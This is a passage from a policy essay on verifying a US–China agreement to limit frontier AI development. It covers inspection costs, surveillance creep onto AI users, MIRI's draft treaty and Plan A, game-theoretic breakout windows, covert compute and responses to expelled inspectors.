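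Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. A drone carries its computer to places inspectors cannot reach, and detailed evidence of how it chooses targets would help an enemy defeat it. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This seems to be a rule of the same kind, because each government could follow it and still have no safe way to show the other that it did.

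### The bill for inspectors, equipment and idle chips

Besides the risk to the parties' secrets, someone has to pay for the monitoring. The inspection posts at Votkinsk and Magna, which cost $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars, are a useful precedent, but they had no data centres to check. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. That money would strengthen the US government's own expertise rather than pay for a treaty.

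The table gives a rough estimate of what a treaty might cost. It assumes 4 million chips at $30,000 each, the figures Baker and colleagues used for replacing chips, and that each chip lasts four years. A year's use of all the chips is therefore worth about $30 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The other assumptions are guesses.

| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident inspectors | 30 at each of 20 sites, at $500,000 a year per person | $300 million a year |
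| Monitoring devices | $1,000 for each chip | $4 billion once |
| Slower computing | Monitoring takes up 1% of the chips' capacity | $300 million a year |
| Stoppages | All chips stand idle for one week a year | About $580 million a year |

On these assumptions, a week's stoppage costs nearly twice as much as all the inspectors. Frequent visits that interrupt work could therefore be more expensive than sensors that run in the background, even if the sensors cost far more to install. A developer that left 200,000 chips idle while waiting for clearance to start a training run would also lose about $4 million a day, although it could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

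These sums are large for an inspectorate but small next to the $120 billion that the chips cost. Coe and Vaynman leave inspection budgets out of their model because such budgets are typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. In Gan's example, by contrast, even the least burdensome monitoring that deters lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, on a scale where survival is worth 1. It is hard to imagine an inspection budget that burdensome, but a loss that large would be more plausible if it included the harm from exposed secrets.

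To some extent, the parties can protect their secrets by giving up computing capacity. With the slow links between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart suggested, an owner would not have to show its code, but it could no longer use the whole site for a large training run, even a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments had a similar option between the world wars. They could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that inspectors would not have to tell a truck factory from a tank factory, but the economic loss would have been far too great. Restricting chip connections would be much less drastic, and the loss would depend on how much of the world's computing goes to large training runs rather than to customers.

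## Surveillance and the concentration of power

Governments and companies can weigh the burdens of a monitoring agreement before they sign it, but their employees and customers take no part in the negotiations, even though monitors may end up watching them too. The risk to these people depends mostly on whether the monitors watch machines, AI developers or everyone who uses AI.

Watching machines means counting chips, metering power and checking whether a data centre has trained a forbidden model. Done well, it reveals almost nothing about any individual. Watching developers means reading their code, work logs and messages, and questioning them about their research. This is intrusive, but it affects a limited group whose work may endanger others. Watching users means recording what people ask AI systems and what the systems do for them. This could eventually expose nearly everyone.

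Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, to produce training data and to help automate the work. Under the inspections they propose, a foreign government could also read these records, which would be a big change even if nobody recorded anything new.

### How monitoring spreads to new targets

In 2020, Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a system that recorded who had been near whom. Ministers said the data would be used only to trace Covid-19 infections. In January 2021, the government acknowledged that the police could also use these existing records in criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime.

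After the attacks of September 2001, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let US investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006, a secret court interpreted "relevant" to cover practically every American's phone records, and the National Security Agency collected them in bulk. The public found out about the collection from a leak in 2013.

AI companies face similar pressure. In February 2026, a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should report users to the police. The deaths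 are a powerful argument for more reporting, and it is hard to think of an equally vivid argument for less.

Equipment built to monitor data centres could also be put to new uses. Cankaya describes the proposed network taps as a versatile platform. Their records could help establish whether chips are training a model or running one, and whether customers are using approved models for permitted purposes. Monitors could move on to checking customers' use without installing new taps, although both sides would have to agree on the new test.

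Monitoring does not inevitably spread beyond its original purpose. American inspectors spent two decades measuring railcars at Votkinsk, and the next treaty ended their presence instead of extending it to other parts of Russian life. But the railcar records were useless to the police. Police forces, tax offices and political parties would be interested in records of what people ask AI systems, so the temptation to expand the monitoring would be much greater.

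### What MIRI's draft agreement would watch

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims to prevent, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It defines its limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used in training.

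| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only approved techniques |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start below the amount of computation used to train existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

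Within 120 days, each country would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 16 H100s, a training run would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would affect very few people's computers. Owners of the smaller clusters that are moved could keep using their chips remotely.

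The monitoring described so far mostly covers machines, but the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, let developers spread training across unmonitored sites or produce better AI chips. Some of this research could continue under supervision. Governments would have to prevent the rest, and could not fund, teach or publish it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience work, and place auditors in selected high-risk organisations.

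The number of people affected would depend on how broadly officials applied the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft targets people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, but its technical body could redefine those topics unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

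There is a serious argument for the research limits. The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, so to maintain the same assurance, monitors would have to watch clusters a third as large each year. Starting from 16 H100s, that would mean 5.3 after one year, 0.6 after three and 0.07 after five, which is within reach of a gaming computer. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. A regime that watched only machines could therefore begin with a few hundred buildings and eventually extend to people's homes. Watching thousands of researchers may avoid the need to watch everyone, if it works. But the smallest research projects would be the hardest to find, because a few people with ordinary computers could carry them out.

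The draft agreement can work without anyone examining most customers' conversations, as long as existing models can do little to create more dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues thought this was still true in August 2025, but warned that governments would need more invasive controls on use once a model could do catastrophic harm merely by running. This is an argument for starting early. Because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, it is also a reason to doubt that an agreement signed in 2027 or later could leave users as free from monitoring as the draft suggests.

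### What Plan A would watch

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, called Plan A, AI development would continue slowly and in public. The deal depends partly on each side's ability to destroy the other's compute.

Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections. Frontier projects would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but keep model weights and some training data secret. Researchers' work would therefore be visible to the whole world, not only to two governments, which would make it harder to use the information selectively. A country's regulators also could not favour a company without leaving evidence for others to find.

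The authors want to treat customers differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that people obviously need privacy when they talk to ChatGPT. The plan sorts AI use into three levels of risk:

1. AI systems that do AI research would run inside the research data centres under strict controls.
2. Systems used for dangerous work, such as building chip-making equipment or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to keep a full log of what they did.
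3. Systems used for anything else could run with zero data retention, which means that the provider does not store the customer's requests or the model's answers. However, only models behind the frontier could offer this in full.

From 2030, the plan would also stop companies from training new advanced open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A user can run a downloaded model on their own hardware, where the provider can't monitor it, and can remove its safeguards. Companies would publish their methods instead, so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. The plan forecasts that about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035.

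Astral Codex Ten calls the phrase "surveillance state" absurd for rules like these. It compares them with American controls on Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, under which factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections while most other people notice nothing. This fairly describes the chip rules, but the drug controls grew to cover patients too. Pharmacies must now enter each patient's purchases in a state database that doctors can search. The Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records from Oregon's database without the court order that state law required, and in 2017 a federal appeals court sided with the agency.

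### Could governments drop the privacy rule?

A critique published the same summer, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, starts from the plan's expectation that nearly the whole economy will run on AI. People will use it to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. Under Plan A, almost all of that work would pass through data centres where governments could physically read the traffic, which would give them access to almost everything. Nobody could avoid these data centres by downloading a new advanced model.

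According to the critique, Plan A caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. A second cap of 100 million applies to "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means providers would keep a random share of conversations. The cap on use with no privacy rule is 100 billion. If the world reached all three caps, about a millionth of this capacity would be fully private. Since these are caps, the private share could be much larger while the world had fewer chips. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures in his reply.

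The more serious problem is that governments could drop the privacy rule without breaking the rest of the deal. The rule protects people who are not parties to the deal, so neither party has much reason to enforce it. If the United States secretly trained a forbidden model, China would be in danger and would have strong reason to respond. But China would lose nothing if the United States began storing its own citizens' conversations, and might do the same.

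Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be even worse under the alternatives, apart from a complete halt. Plan A would leave more companies in more countries with frontier AI, and the public would see far more of how companies train their models and how governments regulate them. He accepted that governments could adopt the plan and later abandon its privacy rule, but said the same was true of every other proposal. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of private use.

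A race won by one or two companies would probably be bad for privacy. A government could put pressure on them in secret, and their customers would have few alternatives. But Plan A would add a physical point where governments can read the traffic, and it would take away new downloadable models. A fair comparison has to count both changes as well as the benefits of having more companies.

His concession seems more useful than the comparison. If the plan works with far more private use and no open-weight ban, it could allow both by default and keep the stricter rules in reserve. But it is less clear that the plan would work as well under those conditions. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, and a covert project could use it without any monitor seeing the traffic.

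Another participant in the same discussion argued that any plan to spread power could be changed slightly to give more power to whoever carries it out, and that the governments and companies in charge would always prefer the changed version. That claim is too strong, because some governments have accepted courts, elections and data-protection laws that limit them, usually because someone at home could make them. The privacy rule would need similar defenders, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not create them. American courts might enforce the rule against their own government, but Chinese courts almost certainly would not.

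Even people sympathetic to Plan A see this weakness. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and drop the requirement to publish algorithms. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) lists domestic governance among the parts the authors are especially uncertain about, and asks for proposals for a regulator that will not be captured.

### Who would hold the power without a deal

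Scher et al. and the AI Futures Project both argue that the race concentrates power more than the agreements they propose would. Scher et al. think that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies build superintelligence that obeys them, a tiny group, or possibly one person, will control all of it for some months and could take over the world.

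Anyone who finds that likely should accept a good deal of monitoring to prevent it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would see more danger in the monitoring, because governments would gain those powers immediately. The argument also doesn't show that the agreements would spread power widely. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and either country could veto its decisions. That is much better than one company's chief executive deciding everything, but other countries would have little say.

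Plan A's critics similarly complain that a small elite would decide which research is permissible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that American and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research and that the evidence behind each ban would be public. Publishing the evidence would help people notice a bad decision, but they would still need some way to overturn it.

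### Bostrom's case for extreme surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) whether any technology could justify watching everyone. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one day someone might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

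In such a world, somebody would eventually do it. If one person in a million wanted to, that would be 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and a system that stopped 99% of them would miss 80. A 32% chance of discovery was enough to deter two calculating governments in Gan's example, but it would be useless here. Only very thorough surveillance could work. Bostrom sketched a version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI and human officers check the recordings. He calculated that at about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

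Bostrom did not claim that such a technology exists or that anyone should build this system now. He also argued that dangers individuals could cause call for preventive policing, while dangers that arise when a few powerful states face bad incentives call for better global governance. Frontier AI development still needs huge data centres, so it mainly poses the second kind of danger, and his argument gives little support to watching everyone who uses AI. That would change if a gaming computer could train a catastrophic model, or if people could download one.

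The main objection is that continuous monitoring may be as harmful as the dangers it is meant to prevent. Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), published in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, that totalitarian regimes have tended to weaken when a leader died and when their subjects could see better societies abroad. A global regime would remove the second source of weakness. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued more broadly in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that researchers who study catastrophes also have to account for the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent them. Bostrom accepted part of this, warning that creating the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use them.

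This warning applies to AI monitoring because the equipment would exist long before anyone knew whether the worst dangers were real. That is a good reason to build equipment that cannot read people's conversations, even if a future government might want it to.

### Why temporary powers stay

Monitoring that is justified during an emergency may not be justified if it never ends. Suppose the chance that someone turns a monitoring system into a tool of repression is 1% a year. Over the 11 years from Plan A's deal to 2040, the total chance is about 10%. Over 50 years, it is about 39%. A government could therefore reasonably accept 11 years of monitoring but reject 50, even if the equipment and rules were the same.

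Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. In November 1979, Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, and presidents were still renewing the emergency more than forty years later. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. By the time it ended in 2017, parliament had written versions of several of its powers into ordinary law.

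Surveillance powers can be hard to end, partly because officials who end one may get the blame for the next disaster, while those who keep it rarely get the blame for anything. Agencies also find new uses for the power and hire people whose jobs depend on it. With AI monitoring, the danger itself may have no obvious end. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions could end after years of success in making AI systems safe and a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, but researchers could disagree indefinitely about whether those conditions had been met.

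MIRI's draft has no expiry date, and its governing council would have to reach consensus to amend it. These terms protect the limits from governments that become impatient, as intended, but they would also let either the United States or China block a reform that would end an abuse.

### What safeguards can and cannot do

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in March 2020. The deadlines still had some value. As one approached in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leak, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. It had renewed the power more readily when the public did not know how the government was using it.

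Expiry dates can also undermine restraint, because inspections no longer deter violations once they end. The agreement could avoid this by keeping the limit on development in force but letting the authority to hold or search personal data expire. MIRI's draft treats emergency changes similarly. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can immediately lower a threshold or widen the research restrictions, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

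Split control means that no party can read the data or change the rules alone. It works best when the parties want different things. The United States and China would each try to stop the other from learning its secrets, but neither has much interest in protecting the other's citizens. Countries whose people use American and Chinese AI services have a stronger interest in protecting those users' privacy. If these countries held one of the keys, or could suspend the agreement's benefits when a provider kept forbidden records, some governments would be both willing and able to enforce the privacy rule. The United States and China might refuse to give them that much influence.

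Public audits work better for monitoring developers than for monitoring users, because a company can publish its training code but not its customers' conversations. Auditors could still publish how many conversations officials had read, for what purpose and with what result. Such figures are valuable, but they can arrive late. In 2014, an independent US oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the phone-records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. By then the programme had been running with the secret court's approval for more than seven years.

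Narrow data collection relies least on anyone's good behaviour, because nobody can misuse data that was never collected. A power meter, for example, cannot reveal what a customer asked. The hashed records described earlier, which *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also proposes, hide conversations from the rival, but the operator's own government can still order the operator to hand over the stored originals.

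How long records are stored therefore matters a great deal. At the rate in the earlier example, an auditor would check about 10 records a day. If the auditor chose them every evening, an operator handling 17 billion requests a day could delete the rest that night, and any particular request would have about a one in 1.7 billion chance of being chosen. But an inspector who began to suspect a covert project in June would want the records from March, and the operator would already have deleted nearly all of them.

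Safety teams have a similar reason to want longer records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company will not keep their requests or the model's answers. It also warns that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and previews a system meant to detect those risks without breaking that promise. If that system works, monitors will have one less reason to ask for everyone's conversations.

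## Why a monitoring regime may not last

Governments that rely on monitoring worry that it will stop working while they still need it, though citizens may fear that it will never end. Gan gives the strongest formal reason to expect this failure. Compute keeps growing during a pause, which makes the pause harder to sustain with each month, even if both countries comply and the inspectors do their jobs well.

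### A shorter window behind the same gap

In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI during a pause but keep adding chips, which they use for customers and safety research. Compute doubles every six months. Because four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, each country's research capacity doubles every year. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a follower that breaks out at month 24 has four times the research capacity it had at the start. It therefore reaches the level at which the leader paused much sooner than if it had broken out at the start.

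| Month of the pause when the follower breaks out | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of joint restraint after monitoring costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower also picks up the leader's ideas, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month however many chips the follower has. The window therefore doesn't shrink to a quarter of its length.

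An open race is worth 1.0 to each country. At month 24 the countries could still deter a breakout, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring. As explained earlier, monitoring can both deter a breakout and be worth paying for only while the window is at least 6.89 months long. In this example the window falls below that length at month 18.9, about halfway through a planned 36-month pause.

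A fixed detection standard would therefore become inadequate over time. Suppose the monitors can discover any breakout within ten months. That is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that breaks out at month 12 overtakes the leader after 8.61 months, possibly before the monitors discover the breakout. Negotiators could write a standard that tightens over time or schedule an earlier end to the pause, but a government that watched only the capability gap would see no reason to do either.

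### What moves the date

The date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan varies them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which monitoring can sustain restraint |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The injured country needs one month to restart its own development | 14.8 |
| It needs two months | 10.9 |
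| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The leader's own breakout also gets faster as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, restraint lasts as long as the game applies. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. A two-month delay in responding shortens the agreement by eight months.

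Restraint fails sooner when rivals are more evenly matched. Between equally capable rivals, a cheater pulls ahead at once, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout if any lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, restraint can last until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, then at the baseline cost restraint cannot start.

This makes the example hard to apply to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is half of Gan's starting window and below the critical 6.89 months. At half the monitoring cost, the critical window would be 3.45 months, so an agreement might still be possible, but with much less time to spare.

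China's share of compute supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China would therefore have about a seventh of the American total, whereas Gan's follower does its own research as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. If China used its chips as productively as the United States, its own research would run at about 37% of the American pace. In the model, the last workable month for followers near that pace with a six-month lag falls between 2.5 and 8.

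### Paying for a longer agreement with safety research

In Gan's baseline, the follower learns how to make AI safe half as fast as the leader does. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader's safety research, and monitors could verify this along with the pause. In the simulations, matching the leader's research lowers the probability of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

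The agreement game instead assumes a probability of 10% when both countries pause. The same proportional cut lowers it to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, so the critical window shrinks from 6.89 to 5.44 months and the last workable date moves to month 25.5. The improvement would hold as long as the extra verification raised the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

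The mechanism is plausible, but applying a percentage from the simulations to an invented number gives only a rough idea of how large its effect would be. Verification may also be harder than it looks. Research on making models follow instructions reliably can make them more useful as well as safer, so inspectors would have to know in some detail what the researchers were doing. Developers guard that information closely, and exposing it could harm them more than the extra inspections would.

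### An agreement that works for four months

The dates so far assume fairly low risks. When Gan instead uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader's threat to resume racing is not credible until month 6.1, and the shrinking window makes monitoring too expensive after month 10.4. Monitoring can therefore sustain restraint only for the 4.3 months in between.

In the milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, cooperation ends at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

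These dates suggest that month 18.9 is an optimistic example, though none of them is a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effect is much less uncertain than the dates, because the window is shorter after two years in every variation Gan tries that starts with a positive window.

### How fast compute is growing

A doubling every six months means fourfold growth each year. Estimates by Epoch AI are mostly lower.

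| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | About 2.5 times a year | 9 months |
| Total computing capacity, reported in November 2026 | 2.6 times in a year | 8.7 months |
| World stock of AI compute in 2025 | 3 times in a year | 7.6 months |
| Largest single AI data centre, since August 2024 | About 3.3 times a year | 7 months |
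| OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025 | About 4 times a year | 6 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, reported in November 2026 | 4.6 times in a year | 5.5 months |

Gan's assumed growth rate matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI but is too fast for the world as a whole. Refitting the model to growth of 2.6 times a year, with the same 12-month window at the start, moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to about month 26. If AI agents do most of the research, the capacity to run them may be the better measure, and the date would be about month 17. With a doubling every three months, it would be month 10.9.

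World compute totals may also overstate the problem. Chips in a monitored data centre help a secret project only if the data centre's owner can use them without the monitors noticing. If the taps and meters work, only the cheater's hidden compute matters, and it may grow much more slowly than the world total. The full growth rate applies if a government can deceive the monitors at declared sites or has decided to cheat openly.

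### Capping compute itself

Limiting the number of chips is the most direct way to stop the window from shrinking. If compute stopped growing on the first day of the pause, Gan's equations would give a constant window of about 15 months. Slowing growth to one doubling a year would still keep the window above 6.89 months for the whole 36-month pause.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would hold back software while compute grew. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled up beside a fire. It recommends instead banning new compute and chip factories at first, and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software.

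Limiting compute while permitting software progress has safety drawbacks. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, but those with less may turn to smaller models that reason in neuralese, internal signals that people cannot read. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so a covert project could benefit from the permitted progress. Separately, customers would lose access to computing that might have been very valuable to them.

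Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but makes a good argument for limiting hardware first. If the limit turns out to be a mistake, governments can allow more chips, although building them takes time. Reversing a decision to leave hardware unlimited would mean destroying data centres that people depend on. A production limit would also be relatively easy to check, because few factories make the leading chips.

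It is less clear how much a compute cap would slow AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. They assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and find that progress should slow in proportion to compute growth. In their illustration, based partly on OpenAI's spending forecasts, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

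In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, even though the compute needed for innovations that took significant resources had doubled every year. He catalogued 36 innovations used in the first stage of training two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute developers had needed to invent each one.

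These results conflict less than they seem to, because a cap could delay ideas that need a lot of compute while leaving those that need little untouched. But Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out rapid progress through software alone, so it is a poor guide to a pause that begins when AI systems can do much of the research themselves.

### A limit that permits more every year

If algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute threshold becomes too lax. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Five months later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well on many tests but took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a tenth as many. A ban on training above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would have stopped the Llama model but allowed DeepSeek-V3.

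MIRI's stricter proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations has the same weakness. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run at the limit could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After three years, it could match a model that once took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

The research restrictions described earlier are meant to slow this erosion. To detect violations, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the methods used in each permitted medium-sized training run with an approved list. A method not on the list would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

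This check is clever because a new algorithm is valuable mainly when somebody uses it. But a cheater could keep its discoveries out of declared runs and save them for a breakout. The check also works best when the approved list rarely changes, which would frustrate developers of harmless systems. A threshold that falls on a published schedule may be enough for a shorter agreement, but a longer one would probably need some control over research, which would be intrusive.

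### Covert projects that grow while inspectors watch elsewhere

While international inspectors were visiting Iran's declared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran was building another under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It disclosed the site to the IAEA in September 2009. Days later, the United States, Britain and France revealed that they already knew about the site, which Western intelligence agencies had found but the inspectors at Natanz could not.

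An AI regime would begin with a similar blind spot. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A covert project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Plan A's scenario, one such project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million.

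Many of those 500,000 chips would wear out within several years, and replacing them would give monitors another chance to notice the project. But better algorithms would make the surviving chips more useful. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after four years each surviving chip would do the work of 81 chips running the original algorithms. If all 500,000 survived, they would do the work of about 40 million.

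Plan A would make this easier by publishing almost all AI research. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale, and designing software that runs efficiently only on the chips in declared data centres. These measures would help, but a skilled team could still adapt a published idea. Eventually, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, academic-grade hardware might be enough to train a dangerous model, and anyone could hide a few machines. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

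A covert project's low chance of success may not deter its builders. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted the plan's estimate that such a project has less than a 10% chance of victory, and objected that China would gain anyway because the agreement slows America. But China would get the same benefit by complying, and would risk losing it by cheating.

In Gan's example, even a small risk of discovery can deter a covert project. Suppose the project costs nothing to run, succeeds 10% of the time, and leaves cooperation intact if it fails unnoticed. Success adds 0.7 to the cheater's payoff and discovery subtracts 1.5, so the project is worth trying only if the chance of discovery is below about 5%. That low threshold is reassuring if governments keep searching for hidden chips, but if they search only at the start and then rely on the register, the chance of discovery could easily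 fall below it.

### When the host sends the monitors home

A government can also expel the inspectors who would detect its cheating. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there to verify the freeze. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme and fuel oil deliveries stopped. That December, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors.

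In January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served almost all of that period in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The other governments knew within days that the monitoring had ended, so better sensors at Yongbyon would have made little difference. Those governments had nearly four years to respond, but their talks and sanctions did not prevent the test.

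Iran reduced access more gradually. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. Iran began withholding camera footage in 2021 and removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some later returned, but the agency had still lost track of Iran's enriched uranium in 2026.

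Each step before the bombing was serious, but none clearly required a drastic response, which is an advantage of removing monitors slowly. The bombing also made the evidence worse. Governments that attack a monitored site may delay a breakout but lose their best way to detect another.

Expelling inspectors would be more dangerous with AI than with nuclear weapons because the equipment would already be running. North Korea had to restart a reactor and separate plutonium from spent fuel, but a developer with a large, legal data centre could begin a forbidden training run on the day the inspectors left.

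An agreement could treat expelling monitors as itself a violation and specify the response in advance. The 2015 Iran deal had such a provision, known as snapback, which let a participant restore UN sanctions without a veto by Russia or China. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, which restored the sanctions but did not recover the missing monitoring records.

A stronger remedy is to make the chips stop working if the agreement breaks down. Under Plan A, as Forethought describes it, American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same messages from the United States. A government that expelled the inspectors would soon lose the use of its chips unless it had secretly disabled the mechanism. However, a rival could also threaten to withhold its messages to get its way in an unrelated dispute.

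### When everyone knows and nobody acts

In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on intelligence that it could not fully publish. Russia denied the charge. American officials said Russia had begun to deploy the missile by early 2017, but the United States did not leave the treaty until August 2019.

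There were sensible reasons to wait. Leaving the treaty would free Russia to deploy the missiles openly, the NATO allies needed time to agree, and a modest number of extra missiles did not give Russia a decisive advantage. But a government with only six months to respond could not accept even a tenth of that delay if it also needed time to catch up.

Larsen and five co-authors propose a much harsher threat for Plan A, which they call mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would place nearly all of its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and stop sending the "continue" messages.

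Forethought doubts that a country would respond to a violation by destroying the other's data centres. If China discovered an American violation and destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return. The United States might by then have copied its new model and algorithms to safety, which would leave China still behind. China's position could even get worse, because each country would fall back on its stored chips. Forethought calculates that China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

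To stop the violator from rebuilding, China would have to destroy chip factories as well as data centres and, in Plan A's later years, much of an economy run by robots. American leaders could do the same to China. A president who had never believed strongly in the danger of AI would have good reason to hesitate, and after a few days it might be too late to act.

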